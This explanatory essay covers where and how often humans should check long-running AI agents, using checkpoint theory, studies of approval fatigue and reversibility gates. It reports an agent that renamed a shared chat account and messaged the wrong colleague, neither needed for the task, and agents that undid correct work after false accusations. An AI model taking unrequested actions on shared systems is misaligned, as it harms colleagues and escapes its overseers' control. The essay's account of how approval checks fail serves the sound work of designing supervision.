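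Computer operators faced the same problem when they decided how often a long job should save its progress. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived a formula for this. A shorter derivation gives the same result. Let C be the time a check takes, M the average time between failures, and T the time between checks. Each hour of work then needs C/T hours of checking. Failures happen 1/M times an hour, and each one destroys half an interval of work on average, so:

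extra time per hour of work = C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when:

T = √(2CM)

Young applied the formula to a computer that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a constant hazard rate, the average time between failures is 27 / ln 2, or 39 hours. If a check takes 5 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1/12 × 39), or about 2.5 hours. The table shows the cost of other choices:

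| Time between checks | Time spent checking | Time spent redoing work | Total extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 0.6% | 17.3% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| 2.5 hours | 3.3% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 8 hours | 1.0% | 10.3% | 11.3% |

These hours measure how long the work would take a person, but an agent may redo it much faster. If redoing an hour's worth of work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time, the best interval rises to about 8 hours of work.

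The formula assumes that failures happen at random and at a constant rate, that somebody notices them immediately, that work restarts from the last checkpoint, and that a check takes much less time than the average gap between failures. Agents often carry on without noticing their mistakes, which breaks the second assumption. If an error stays hidden until the next check and the agent has to redo the whole interval, the best spacing drops to √(CM), or 1.8 hours. This figure still assumes that the reviewer finds every error.

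Going back to a checkpoint helps only with temporary failures, because a lasting fault will stop the work again. Toueg and Babaoğlu noted this in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, which extended the theory to sequences of unequal steps, where saving takes longer at some points than at others. Many agent errors are lasting. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. A reviewer has to correct such a fault before the agent continues.

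*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to people supervising agents. The researchers first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants usually looked at the final result, searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model to find the set of checkpoints that minimizes the total expected time for these stages. The model treats the task as a chain, in which everything after the first mistake is wrong until somebody corrects that mistake.

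In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or cooked in a video game. Checking at the points the model chose took an average of 229 seconds per task, versus 265 seconds for checking only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

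The experiment favoured extra checks, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model put a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only at the end when it got 99% right. For the 99% agent, Young's formula gives a similar interval of 14 steps. When the researchers made four middle steps less reliable than the others, the model put more of the checks there.

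### Early checks and late checks

If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, checks should be closer together at the beginning. A rough way to space them is to replace 1/M in Young's formula with the hazard rate at each moment. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a κ of 0.6, the best interval grows from 1.7 hours after the first hour of work to 2.6 hours after eight hours and 3.3 hours after 27. It grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the hazard rate.

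METR's curves may fall only because some tasks are safer than others, while the risk within each task stays the same. Early checks are still useful then, because they help show whether a task is one of the safer ones. In the earlier mixture, half the tasks had a half-life of 30 minutes and half had one of 8 hours. If the first hour's work is free of errors, the chance that the task has the 8-hour half-life rises from 50% to 79%, so the reviewer can wait longer before the next check.

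The restarted coding runs are also evidence for checking early, since the largest loss usually came before the agent's first edit. A good time to check is after the agent has settled on a diagnosis but before it changes anything.

If agents drift off course gradually, some checks should also come later. Lee proposed checking each run when it is 75% complete and restarting the third of runs that have departed furthest from the usual tools. Lee estimated that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. This is a statistical model's prediction, and it assumes that the new runs would follow the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. Without that assumption, the gain would probably be about half as large, because the average run in this sample succeeded only about 49% of the time. A real monitor would also have to estimate when a run is 75% complete, because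 nobody knows that in advance.

### Where alternatives rejoin

In a branching task, a check on one route is useless if the agent takes another, so checks work better at points that all the routes share. In Hu Wei's bug fix, every path through the dependencies includes the analysis of the cause (step 5) and the final report (step 10). Between those two steps, either patch has to pass the tests (step 8).

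A check on the analysis covers both searches and both files. If each step is 95% reliable, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the first five steps has gone wrong. The tests cover whichever patch the agent chose, so nobody needs to inspect patch A separately or decide in advance which patch is better. The tests don't cover the documentation update (step 9), so a mistake there would reach the report, and a person who checks the final report has to read the documentation too.

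These shared points are easier to identify as results than as actions. "The program passes its login tests" can be a checkpoint even if the agent writes a third patch nobody expected.

An agent that repairs its own mistakes needs fewer checks. In the earlier calculation, an agent that caught nine errors in ten left about a ninth as many uncorrected, so by Young's formula its checks could be three times as far apart. Its supervisor should concentrate on errors that the agent is unlikely to notice or can't undo.

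If agents fail because one part of a task is too hard for them, the human check belongs at that part, wherever it falls in the task. More frequent checks elsewhere would add little. Sending the work back to the same agent won't help much, so the reviewer may have to do the hard part or give it to a more capable agent.

### Guarding against harm

Checks on necessary steps help a task succeed, but an agent can do harm through an action the task never required. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only the renaming and a message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent, according to Wang and colleagues, and neither was necessary for the task.

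If the supervisor had planned to check three necessary results (the agent has found the repository, copied it and started the server), none of the checks would have happened, because the agent never achieved any of them. A rule that the agent must ask before changing a shared system would have interrupted it at most twice, first before it renamed the account. The 81 turns of waiting needed a different rule that stops a run when it makes no progress.

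Irreversible actions seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built by its customers, and estimated that 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible. Claude made this estimate from limited information about each action. If it is about right, a check before every irreversible action would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions.

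Deciding which actions count can be hard. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. They call an action fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't fully undo posting it, because people may already have read it. Restoring an old copy of a file can do damage if a colleague has edited the file since.

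Waghmare and Sufi tested how often a gate built on these classes would have required approval in recorded runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times, so the finer classes didn't reduce interruptions. But the gate would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to an attack, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

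Raters can also disagree about which class applies. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals.

In a survey of such safeguards, *Cordon* (2026) points out that a check before an action can prevent damage, while a check afterwards has more evidence but may come too late. An approval can also go out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that has passed its tests and is ready for use. By the time the agent releases it, someone may have added a harmless note to its record, or a later test may have failed. A guard that looks only for changes will stop the agent in both cases. To stop only the unsafe release, the guard has to check whether the snapshot is still fit for use.

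Agents can't yet be trusted to always judge for themselves when to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, was right about both when to act and when not to in only 59.5% of the task pairs. Of the benchmark's 541 tools, 176 can change something, so a check on agents' actions could skip the other two thirds.

### Judging the steps or the result

A reviewer can judge how an agent worked, which researchers call process supervision, or only what it produced, which they call outcome supervision. The early experiments used these methods to train models on mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school problems, but models trained only on outcomes more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

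In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to choose the best of many solutions to harder problems. A model trained on judgements of each step chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

Mathematics suits process supervision because one invalid step usually breaks an argument. The same is true of any chain. Checking each step finds an error sooner, but it leads to the same verdict as checking whether the final result is complete and correct. In a task that allows repair, the two checks can disagree, because an agent may make several mistakes, fix them and finish with a good result.

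Outcome supervision can miss harm. If the colleague had told the agent where the repository was and the agent had started the server, a check of the server would have passed, even though the chat account still had the wrong name.

More recent work on agents suggests that reviewers should look at evidence as well as the agent's own account. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs. They didn't rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so 70 is an estimate of how many errors were visible, and a real reviewer might miss some. People in the study by Zhou and colleagues encountered an agent whose list of actions recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July.

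Process supervision can also mark a valid but unusual path as wrong. Suppose 60% of the successful runs of a task search the web and the other 40% get the same facts from a database. Lee's list of usual tools would include the search tools but not the database, so the monitor could restart a database run that was going well. Lee acknowledges that the measure works less well when a task has several good routes.

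False alarms add up over a long task, just as errors do. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, 39% of flawless 50-step runs will have at least one rejection. Some reviewers would do far worse. The newest language models that Shen and colleagues tested reported mistakes in most successful runs.

A false alarm wastes time, and it can also cause damage because agents may believe it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often damaged correct work when a user wrongly accused them of an error. One safeguard blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence of a mistake or the user confirmed the request a second time. This cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%. An instruction to find new evidence before undoing verified work cut them by 69% without blocking any tools. A reviewer who objects to an unfamiliar method should therefore have to point to something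 wrong with the result or some harm the method would do.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before each action unless users turned this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved its actions about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

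Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions small.

People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Claude also created some checkpoints by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

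Among agents that Anthropic's customers built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every action becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so the tasks with the most opportunities for error may get less supervision per action.

Frequent approval also seems to make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected actions during a coding session, and the testing company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or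 more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaced most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during the session is a serious problem for any plan that relies on constant approval. In Young's formula, every check is equally effective, but here each additional request may make later ones less effective.

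Adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Safety engineers allow for this kind of dependence when two people check the same valve.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This suggests that many people are willing to intervene when an agent asks them about its approach before it starts work. It doesn't show that 39% of the plans contained errors, because some of the rejections must have been about preferences.
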